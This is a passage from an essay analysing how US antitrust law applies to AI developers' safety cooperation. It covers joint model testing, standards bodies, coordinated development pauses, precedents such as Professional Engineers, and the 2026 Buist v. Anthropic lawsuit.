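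A court may give little weight to the safety of people who never buy a model, though those people would suffer most from a biological attack. The developers would therefore want evidence that customers care about the test. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said their cross-tests could help businesses choose between models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Informing buyers in this way benefits competition, provided the developers publish the results.

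The court would also examine the project's restrictions. Suppose the developers' contract contains these five.

| Restriction | Reason for it | Could the test run without it? |
|---|---|---|
| No training on test outputs | Prevents copying | Probably not |
| Testers stay off product and pricing work for six months | Keeps secrets from commercial staff | Yes, but with more risk of leaks |
| Findings stay secret until the fault is fixed | Keeps the method from attackers | Not safely |
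| No release until all three models have passed | Gives everyone time to fix faults | Yes |
| No joint tests with other developers | Keeps the team's methods exclusive | Yes |

The ban on release is the most dangerous of these because it lets one company's failed test hold back two other products. The ban on other joint tests is also hard to defend, since it makes dangerous faults less likely to be found. A plaintiff might add that an outside evaluator could do all the testing. *Alston* gives the developers leeway to answer with a sensible reason for using one another's testers, such as knowledge that outsiders lack.

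A separate testing team is the main safeguard, but it works only if the testers cannot casually tell their old colleagues what they learn. The developers could keep the models on machines that record every query, have a lawyer check each report for business information, and delete the outputs afterwards. Technology may reduce the need for trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for proprietary benchmarks. Such a system could in principle score a model without showing the tester the model or the developer the questions. Registering the project under the research joint venture statute could also limit damages.

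### Launch plans and a common tester

Suppose the joint team's reports also show when each model will launch. One developer had planned to cut its price from $20 to $15 a month in March, before a rival's new model arrived. It learns from a report that the rival will launch nothing until June, so it keeps the price at $20 until then. If it has 5 million subscribers, they pay $75 million more over the three months. The plaintiff can now show a concrete harm, and sharing the launch date did not improve the test. To avoid this, the team could keep dates out of its reports and test every model on a fixed calendar, so that developers can infer little about a rival's launch from its booking.

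Having an independent tester run the evaluations means rival developers' staff don't have to work together directly, but the tester can become the hub of an agreement among the developers, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The tester's separate contracts with each developer are the spokes, and an understanding among the developers is the rim. In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema chain was the hub, and the agreement the Supreme Court inferred among the film distributors was the rim.

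A tester that tells three developers separately that their models have the same fault has probably not created an agreement among them. If the tester tells each developer that the other two will delay their launches provided that it does the same, and all three then delay, the case looks much more like *Interstate Circuit*. The tester could be liable too, even though it sells no models. An auditor whose findings trigger pauses at several companies would need to be particularly careful.

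Shared testers may soon matter more. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Several developers may well hire the same firm. Sharing an auditor is not in itself an agreement between developers, but the auditor should keep each client's plans separate and avoid passing promises between them.

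Publishing the results would help because buyers would then learn what rivals learn. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outside evaluators may publish because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear is a legitimate reason to withhold details of how a model works, but a weaker reason to withhold a bad score. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about whether evaluators are independent.

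### Binding thresholds and captured standards

In the original example, each developer could ignore the test result. Suppose the three developers now agree that none will sell a model that scores above 20 on the biological weapons test. This agreement directly restricts what each may sell, so a plaintiff no longer has to infer a restraint from an exchange of information. Customers who would have bought a model scoring 25 lose that option. The developers can argue that a minimum standard makes customers trust AI products more, and courts often accept this kind of argument for technical standards. They would still have to explain why the limit should be 20 and why publishing the scores would not be enough.

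Standards also give established companies a way to keep out new ones. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel offered a rival device with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president who sat on the engineering society's committee for boiler standards helped write a question to the society about time delays, and the committee's chairman drafted a reply that cast doubt on their safety. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it.

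In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a fire safety association was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic tubing for wiring in tall buildings. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. They broke none of the association's rules. Allied Tube, one of these makers, claimed the protection that antitrust law gives to lobbying, because many state and local governments adopt the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected this claim, accepting that private safety standards can help competition, but only if the process keeps members from biasing the result to suppress competitors.

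An AI standard could raise the same problem even if everyone acted in good faith. Suppose the three developers require that the maker of any model be able to withdraw it after release. That rule has a good safety argument behind it, but it would exclude every open-weight model, since anyone can download and keep a copy. A court would ask who voted, what evidence they had and whether another rule would have dealt with the same danger. The group would face less legal risk if outside experts held most of the votes, if it published its reasons, and if nobody could rule on a competitor's product.

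Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027 and are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA's rules, as Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) explains. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, Stan writes, but went ahead without it after a draft White House order stalled.

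The lack of a supervisor matters legally as well as politically, because a purely private body has little protection if its members write rules that favor themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta and many open-source developers will probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body's standards could cover these developers later, once their models are capable enough. They would then have to meet rules their competitors wrote, so it would be wise to give them a say from the start.

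### Refusing a rival

Suppose the three developers in the earlier example have no binding threshold, and a fourth asks to join. If they refuse, that is a joint refusal to deal, also called a group boycott.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limits the use of the per se rule against boycotts. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest, which shared its profits with members, expelled Pacific Stationery without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because a cooperative needs membership rules and Pacific had not shown that this one had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. The lack of a hearing was not enough to make the expulsion illegal per se.

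On the original facts, the fourth developer could test its model elsewhere, and the refusal might do it very little harm. If most banks and hospitals bought only models that the joint team had passed, exclusion would shut it out of a large part of the market. The reason for refusing would matter too. The three could require the fourth developer to protect unreleased models from theft, provided they met the same standard themselves. They would find it much harder to defend a refusal that followed its decision to undercut their prices. Written criteria and a way to appeal would make it easier to prove why they refused.

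### The dispute over Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing raises the same questions. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 so that selected organizations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, to secure their software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations also got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more and reported that the earlier participants had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

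Singh argues that the program could be a concerted refusal to deal. Google can secure its browser with the model while competing browser makers wait, and CrowdStrike gains a similar advantage over smaller security firms. She also suspects the talk of danger may be partly marketing. She notes that OpenAI initially held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not follow the model's eventual release. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, some of Anthropic's customers have a broader suspicion that the company keeps the best technology for its own products.

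Anthropic gives security as its reason for limiting access. At the launch it warned that attackers could use the same model to break into systems before their owners had repaired them, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported. In June Anthropic said it was working towards general access but did not yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It chose new participants largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The potential damage is a plausible reason to admit the maker of a major operating system before the maker of a little-used app. It explains less well why a security firm with important customers should wait if it can keep the model safe.

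A weakness of the refusal charge is that Section 1 requires an agreement. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company acting alone may generally choose its customers, and Anthropic describes the admission requirements as its own. The charge would be much stronger if Google or CrowdStrike had helped keep a competitor out. Anthropic says the June expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, security specialists and the US government. This does not come close to proving a boycott, but a plaintiff would ask what the partners had said about the new applicants.

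Under *Northwest Wholesale*, it would also matter how long the partners had something that outsiders could not get. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were already offering counterparts of their own to major organizations, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. But even a short head start can matter in security if an excluded company's product stays open to attack in the meantime.

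The partners also share information and best practices with one another, and several of them compete. As in *Interstate Circuit*, the program has a hub, Anthropic, and spokes, the partners. Discussing how to repair a flaw does not create the rim, an agreement among the partners to restrain competition, but a joint decision to keep the repair from outsiders might. Tech Brew reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to any contract that restricts an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. His concern was security, but freedom to warn outsiders would also reduce the antitrust risk.

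Singh recommends asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed project. She wants the Department to check that partners use the model only to make their systems more secure, not to improve their commercial products. Those two uses are hard to separate for CrowdStrike, which sells security, or for a browser maker whose customers want a safe browser. It would be easier to enforce a time limit on exclusive access and a rule that any applicant meeting the security requirements gets equal terms.

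## Agreements to pause or slow development

A coordinated pause is the form of safety cooperation most likely to violate Section 1, because developers temporarily give up the freedom to decide alone whether to release their models, which they keep after a joint test. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a detailed scheme that Felstead summarizes in five steps.

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
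2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

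If developer A finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, it can stop work on its own without any antitrust risk. The risk arises when developers B and C also stop under an agreement to pause similar models. Their models have failed no test and may have been about to launch, but their customers have to wait because of a fault in A's product. How many customers wait depends on how the agreement defines "similar". If the word covers every model of comparable size, one failed test could halt all frontier development.

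The promise not to publish is a separate restriction. It is clearly justified for instructions on making a nerve agent, but if it covered all related research, it would also keep universities and smaller companies from learning how to find the fault in their own models.

### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. The ratings below follow Felstead's analysis.

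| Version | What developers promise | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low |
| Pausing agreement | They promise one another to pause after any member's failed test | High, with a real risk of per se treatment |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises an auditor to pause after its own or another developer's failed test | Substantial, but easier to defend |
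| Legal requirement | Nothing, because the law orders the pause | None for obeying the law |

A lab that decides on its own to pause development faces little antitrust risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. If Lab B pauses after reading Lab A's public announcement, that reaction alone is not an agreement. Private calls between the two labs that week would make a plaintiff's case much stronger.

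In a pausing agreement, developers promise one another by contract to hire a third party to test their models, to report failures to the other signatories, and to stop certain work until they meet agreed thresholds. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as a horizontal output restriction and condemn it without considering its justification.

With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a contract with the auditor rather than with its rivals, but still promises to stop when the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. Felstead points out that this works much like a promise between the developers, since one firm's failure suppresses another firm's output. He thinks an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion could support an argument for the rule of reason. The separate contracts probably add little protection if, as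 in *Interstate Circuit*, each developer signed knowing that the plan depended on the others. Dropping the promise to stop after another company's failure would protect the developers more. Each contract would then only keep a developer from working on a model that had failed its own test, but the pause would no longer be coordinated.

A developer that pauses because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. In his June 2026 article, Felstead called a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

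### Why an effective pause leaves evidence

A pause without commitments may not last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. The terms must also specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, which makes verification difficult, and a company that secretly continues could take the lead.

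The invented payoffs used earlier for safety work can show how much verification a pause needs. Let each of two companies get 3 if both pause and 4 if it secretly keeps working while the other pauses. If an inspector catches the cheat with probability *q* and the cheat then loses 2, cheating is worth 4 − 2*q*. Pausing is the better choice only if

3 > 4 − 2*q*, or *q* > ½

With a penalty of 1, cheating is worth 4 − *q*, so even certain detection would only make the company indifferent between cheating and complying. A pause therefore needs both a good chance of catching cheats and a penalty large enough to deter them.

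Felstead concludes that the features that could make a pause work also establish the existence and terms of a potentially illegal agreement. A signed commitment proves the agreement, notices of failed tests prove that the companies communicated, and inspection records show that each expected the others to comply. The penalty clause is perhaps the most useful evidence for a plaintiff, because a company that had decided on its own to pause would have no reason to accept punishment for changing its mind. Cartels also monitor their members and punish those who sell too much, to enforce their agreements.

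Developers could keep the notices and drop the rest of the agreement. A would warn B and C about the nerve agent result, and B and C would each test their own models and decide alone what to do. A court would ordinarily judge that exchange under the rule of reason. Warnings would be enough if the main danger were that B and C did not know what their models could do. If they knew and kept going because they feared falling behind, a warning would change little.

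### The case for per se illegality

The argument that a coordinated pause is illegal per se has five premises, and the developers have some reply to each.

1. The developers agreed to stop. Each can answer that it stopped for its own reasons. That is a good answer if its files contain a failed test and no messages from rivals, but a hopeless one if it signed a contract.
2. They are competitors. They can hardly deny this about their assistants. They might argue that research on future models is not yet a product, but the Justice Department has treated research as something companies compete in, notably when it sued the carmakers in 1969.
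3. The pause reduces output. The developers can reply that existing models stay on sale and that a model that fails a serious safety test was never fit to sell. This works for A. It does not explain why B and C should withhold models that may be safe, and a customer who waits six months for a better model has lost something even if the old one still works.
4. Agreements to reduce output are illegal per se. The developers can reply that the Supreme Court wrote "ordinarily" in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* and then made an exception for college football. But the Court made it because that product could not exist unless competitors agreed on limits, and developers already sell frontier models without a joint pause. Their better reply is that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, and that pauses triggered by safety tests are new to them.
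5. No justification counts under the per se rule. This is correct, so the developers have to persuade the court to apply the rule of reason and then offer a justification that it accepts.

The design of the pause would affect the fourth point most. An open-ended promise to release nothing new resembles an ordinary output restriction, whatever the developers' motive. A judge would have more reason to look at the facts if the pause were short, covered only models with a specified dangerous ability, and ended when an independent tester cleared them. Even then, the developers would have to overcome a 1978 precedent.

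### Professional Engineers and the safety defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, of whom 12,000 were consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and other structures for clients. Its code of ethics barred them from giving a client information to compare prices before the client had chosen an engineer. The client was supposed to choose an engineer by background and reputation, then negotiate the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could try another engineer. A member whose client insisted on comparing prices had to withdraw.

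The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society replied that designing an efficient structure takes expensive testing and calculation, and that engineers competing on price would cut that work. It argued that the cheapest bidder would win regardless of ability, which would endanger the public. The trial court ruled against the society without deciding whether any of this was true.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court had not needed to decide the question. Under the rule of reason, it explained, courts consider only whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, not every reasonable argument for it. In claiming that the ban protected quality, the society assumed that it would keep fees up, and so confirmed the harm to competition. The Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In passing that law, Congress had already judged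 that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, and anyone who thinks an industry is an exception must ask Congress to exempt it.

The Court also rejected an exception for potentially dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, it reasoned, so such an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Individual clients could still put safety ahead of price, and individual engineers could still refuse to quote a fee before understanding the job. The federal government had to choose engineers by roughly the society's method, but one buyer's decision to forgo price competition did not entitle the sellers to impose that choice on every other buyer.

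Developers would be making nearly the same argument if they said that competition forces them to release models too early, so they must stop competing for a while. They could try to distinguish their case by arguing that the Court's reasoning depends on customers who can choose a safer product, while the people most at risk from an AI-assisted biological attack may never have bought an AI product. This is a serious economic objection, but it also applies to engineering. A collapsing bridge can kill people who did not hire the engineer, and the Court knew that engineering projects affect the public at large.

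The size of the harm is a better distinction. The Court conceded that competition might occasionally produce bad results. Markets usually recover from these because customers leave, victims sue and firms improve their products, but they may not recover from a catastrophe that kills millions. Felstead accepts that treating frontier AI as different in kind may have merit, and suggests that courts might look more charitably on monitored pauses that follow a failed test. But the Court left exceptions for particular industries to Congress, and a lower court would have to follow that ruling. A judge may also be more inclined to leave the decision to elected officials when the danger is larger.

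Two justices took a slightly less strict view. Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, wrote that the Court did not need to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever count in defense of a profession's rules. He voted against the society because its rule was far too broad, stopping a client from consulting several engineers at once even if the client had given all of them complete information about the project. A narrow pause would avoid that objection, but his opinion was not the majority's and concerned professions with a long history of self-regulation.

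Antitrust experts still read the 1978 decision strictly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous answers about how the law should treat agreements to slow AI. One respondent said the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from offsetting competitive harm with benefits such as safety, and worried that accepting one goal other than competition would invite many others. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

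### Ancillary pauses and better products

The developers could argue that the pause supports something already valued under competition law, rather than that competition is dangerous. For example, they might present the pause as ancillary to joint safety research.

Joint safety research could justify a pause only if the research depended on it, as the shared building in *Polk Bros.* depended on the stores' promises. Usually it will not, because three companies can study how models learn to make nerve agents while each continues to sell its own models. A narrower restriction is easier to justify. If company A explains to B and C exactly how its model acquired the ability, they could use the explanation to build stronger models, so A might refuse to share it unless they promise not to. The companies might also agree to delay publishing a flaw, or releasing a model known to have it, until they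 have finished a joint repair. Both restrictions would end with the project, and neither would stop unrelated work.

In guidelines published in 2000, the agencies adopted a similar test. They said they would apply the rule of reason to restraints reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits of a real collaboration, even if those restraints would otherwise be illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but the courts' doctrine remains. The federal statute that protects joint research doesn't solve the problem either, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products.

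The developers could also argue that a pause improves the product, since a model released in September with good safeguards may be worth more to customers than one released in April without them. But if customers value the safeguards, any developer could attract them by waiting on its own, and it is unclear why its rivals would need to wait too. If customers do not value the safeguards, the improvement is hard to count as a benefit to competition.

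One possible answer is that customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so they would not reward a developer that waits. But publishing the test results would help with that and restrict competition much less. A better answer is that the developers share a reputation. If B's model caused a disaster, hospitals and banks might stop buying from A and C as well, however careful those two had been. In that case, a pause that prevented the disaster would increase sales in the long run. The developers would need evidence for this, such as customers who left the whole industry after one company's accident. They would also have to explain how their argument differs from the engineers', since they would still be protecting customers by limiting what customers can buy.

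### The carmakers and the smog

The closest American precedent for a pause involved car pollution. By the early 1950s, scientists had linked the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. In 1953 the carmakers agreed to research the problem together, and they later agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. The federal government encouraged them to cooperate, according to Time. In 1964 S. Smith Griswold, a Los Angeles air pollution official, concluded that the arrangement had guaranteed no manufacturer "would break ranks", as quoted in The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*. Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, pointed out to Griswold and the Justice Department that the arrangement might violate antitrust law.

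A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment. In January 1969, the Justice Department brought a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying related patents.

General Motors had developed a part that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models. One of the Justice Department's charges was that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. The department also said that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the companies had fitted them only because outside firms had developed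 similar devices. The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted.

No court decided who was right. The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, and the companies refused to admit liability. States, cities and counties tried to intervene because an admission would have helped them claim triple damages. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to let them intervene but allowed them to seek the grand jury's evidence by subpoena. Private suits went ahead separately. In the 1973 ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge was skeptical of plaintiffs who were trying to bring a pollution complaint under antitrust law. The plaintiffs had conceded that they would not prove any specific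 delay.

The original settlement also barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's revised order, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), forbade agreements to delay installation or to restrain any company's own decision on installation dates, but expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. European regulators made a similar distinction in a diesel emissions case half a century after the original settlement.

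The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Justice Department accused the carmakers of delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would delay a product to make it safer. The case also ended in a settlement, which sets no precedent on whether the conduct was illegal. But it shows that a joint project with a public purpose, even one the government encourages, does not protect an agreement about timing. It also shows how a pause could damage safety. If A, B and C must all wait until all three have fixed a fault, A gains little by fixing it first, and a slow member can hold up the others. The developers could avoid this by letting each resume as soon as its own model passes. They should also leave each free to add safeguards, or publish how it made them, without asking the others.

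### Conditional promises made in public

A company might hope to avoid a contract by saying publicly what it would do if others did the same. Anthropic made such a statement on June 4, 2026, a date given in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. In a piece about the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors, the company's Anthropic Institute said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and it promised to help build systems for developers to check on one another. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

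Such a statement is unilateral if no rival replies, so Section 1 does not apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act still can. The Commission has used the Act's ban on "unfair methods of competition" against invitations to collude, which are proposals to competitors that would create an illegal agreement if they accepted.

A company can invite a competitor to collude through a public statement. Valassis and News America were the only two American publishers of the coupon booklets that come with Sunday newspapers, and they had been in a price war. On a 2004 call with stock analysts, Valassis's chief executive described in detail how the company would stop undercutting News America, and said it would resume the price war if News America did not respond in kind. The Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis with inviting collusion, although it did not allege that News America had accepted. Valassis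 settled in 2006 without a trial, so the case is better evidence of the Commission's view of such statements than of how a court would rule.

The Commission objected partly because Valassis had told the analysts more than investors needed to know. Asking whether a statement goes beyond what its audience needs to know also helps to sort what a developer might say about a pause.

| Invented statement | Likely reading | Reason |
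|---|---|---|
| "We will not release a model that fails this test." | Unilateral | Depends only on the company's own model |
| "Congress should require every developer to pause." | Lobbying | Asks the government to act |
| "We would probably pause if others verifiably did." | Uncertain | Depends on rivals but leaves the terms open |
| "We will pause on March 1 if our two main rivals do, and restart on April 1 if they have not." | Probably an invitation | Tells named rivals what to do, by when, and what happens if they refuse |

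Anthropic's statement is closest to the third of these. It names no rival or date, says only what the company expects it would do, and leaves open what would trigger or end a pause. Customers, employees and governments also have a legitimate interest in knowing the company's view. However, the condition is about what competitors do, and the essay announces conversations with other AI companies about better options for coordination. The statement still looks more like a policy position than an offer, partly because the verification systems it depends on did not exist.

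The risk would grow if Anthropic supplied the missing terms or if its competitors responded. If three developers published matching promises and an inspector then confirmed that all three had stopped, a plaintiff could call the promises an offer and acceptance, and cite *Interstate Circuit* to show that an agreement needs no signature. A consumer lawsuit makes a similar argument about statements by company leaders in September 2026, though its plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, as Huamani reports.

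The developers could reply that a company may lawfully watch its rivals and respond to what they do. That reply is more convincing if one company pauses first, without asking for anything, and the others decide independently to follow. It becomes less convincing the more the companies tell one another in advance. But a company that would like to pause and is afraid to go first needs advance assurance that its rivals will follow.

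Developers can reduce antitrust risk by tying a promise to pause to a danger rather than to a rival's behavior. A company could say that it will stop training any model that passes a certain level on a test of autonomous AI research, and will resume once an outside evaluator finds its safeguards adequate. Its rivals could adopt a similar policy if their own staff thought it wise. The company could still lose ground to a rival that kept going, so it might have to set the threshold high enough that it would be willing to stop alone. It can ask the government to impose a lower threshold on all developers. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court upheld an order forbidding the engineers' society to call competitive bidding unethical, but the Justice Department told the Court that the engineers could still try to influence government action.

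## The consumer lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement

In September 2026, four chatbot subscribers asked a federal court in California to treat a public exchange between rival executives as an illegal agreement. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, depends almost entirely on what those executives said over four days.

### From the essay to the lawsuit

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and he thought some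 of this coordination would need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman replied the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026): "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also bring in independent evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day.

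On Monday, September 14, Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. He accepted that pacing meant slower progress, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On Tuesday, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

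The subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on Friday, September 18, in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The suit alleges a horizontal agreement to improve competing products more slowly, which the plaintiffs say makes subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

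The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. It also does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs have little need to allege this, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defense.

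None of the four companies immediately commented when the Associated Press asked the next day. Press reports on the case, mostly from its first days, mention no ruling or response in court. Defendants usually respond first with a motion to dismiss, and the companies' public statements suggest what they would argue. OpenAI says its safety work with rivals needs no waiver. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei calls the steps Anthropic has taken "voluntary and unilateral".

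### Whether the statements show an agreement

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. *Twombly*, the telephone case, set the standard for Section 1. The facts must make an agreement plausible, which means more than possible, though it need not be probable. If the facts fit independent decisions just as well, the judge dismisses the case. The Supreme Court wanted weak cases to end early partly because gathering and handing over evidence in an antitrust case costs so much that defendants may settle claims they would probably defeat.

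The *Twombly* plaintiffs also relied on a public statement. The chief executive of Qwest, one of the telephone companies, had told a newspaper that entering a neighbor's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court let the trial judge read the rest of the article, in which the executive also said that the business model made no economic sense. The judge in *Buist* could likewise read each essay and post in full, which would help the defendants.

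Altman's "I agree" can mean that he shares Amodei's opinion, and companies may lawfully hold the same opinion. His promise to "do the same" is a commitment to let evaluators in, which does not in itself slow anything down. His remark about not waiting for an exemption is less damaging when read in full, because he wanted to begin "the work of providing this confidence", meaning public confidence that AI companies will act responsibly. He mentioned independent auditors and said OpenAI now writes safety cases (explicit arguments that a planned training run is safe enough to start), and OpenAI can do both without coordinating with competitors.

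Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that three of the four companies were in contact before the public exchange. They can pair it with Altman's remark that OpenAI had been discussing pacing "in recent weeks". Still, an opportunity to agree does not prove an agreement, and the companies could have spent those weeks on testing standards. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company seems to depend on Musk's public reply and is the weakest of the four.

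The plaintiffs present the waiver request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The first inference is weak because a person who asks for permission may well not have acted yet, and Amodei was asking for permission to hold conversations. The second inference is a little stronger, but only if the work Altman wanted to begin was a joint slowdown.

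Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a passage that receives less attention but may hurt the defendants more. It is close to an admission that slowing down alone would hurt a developer commercially, which would make a simultaneous slowdown look coordinated. Anthropic could answer with the November essay, in which he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He wrote it after the plaintiffs sued, so a court may give it little weight.

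The plaintiffs' best precedent is a 2015 lawsuit in which passengers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of agreeing to limit the number of seats they flew. The passengers relied heavily on executives' public talk of "capacity discipline", and a federal judge in Washington let the case go forward in 2016. But they could also point to years when the airlines had held back growth. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before anyone could have observed much of a slowdown.

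On the statements alone, the complaint looks to contain too few facts to survive, but judges usually let plaintiffs try again with more, and these plaintiffs may find some. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. The plaintiffs would need facts linking that delay to a promise between rivals, such as a message about it. If they could prove the link, they would have a serious argument for per se treatment.

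### Who lost what

To collect damages, subscribers must show that they have already lost money or value. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so it is the easier claim for plaintiffs who sued so early. Antitrust law protects buyers from worse products as well as higher prices, so the subscribers allege a valid kind of harm, but it is difficult to prove that the products are worse and by how much.

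The natural method is to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. The rate of improvement before September 12 is a bad baseline, because Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Progress after that date could outpace the previous year's and still be slower than it would have been under competition. Comparing the four with a developer outside the alleged agreement would avoid this problem, but that developer would also differ in money, staff and computing power.

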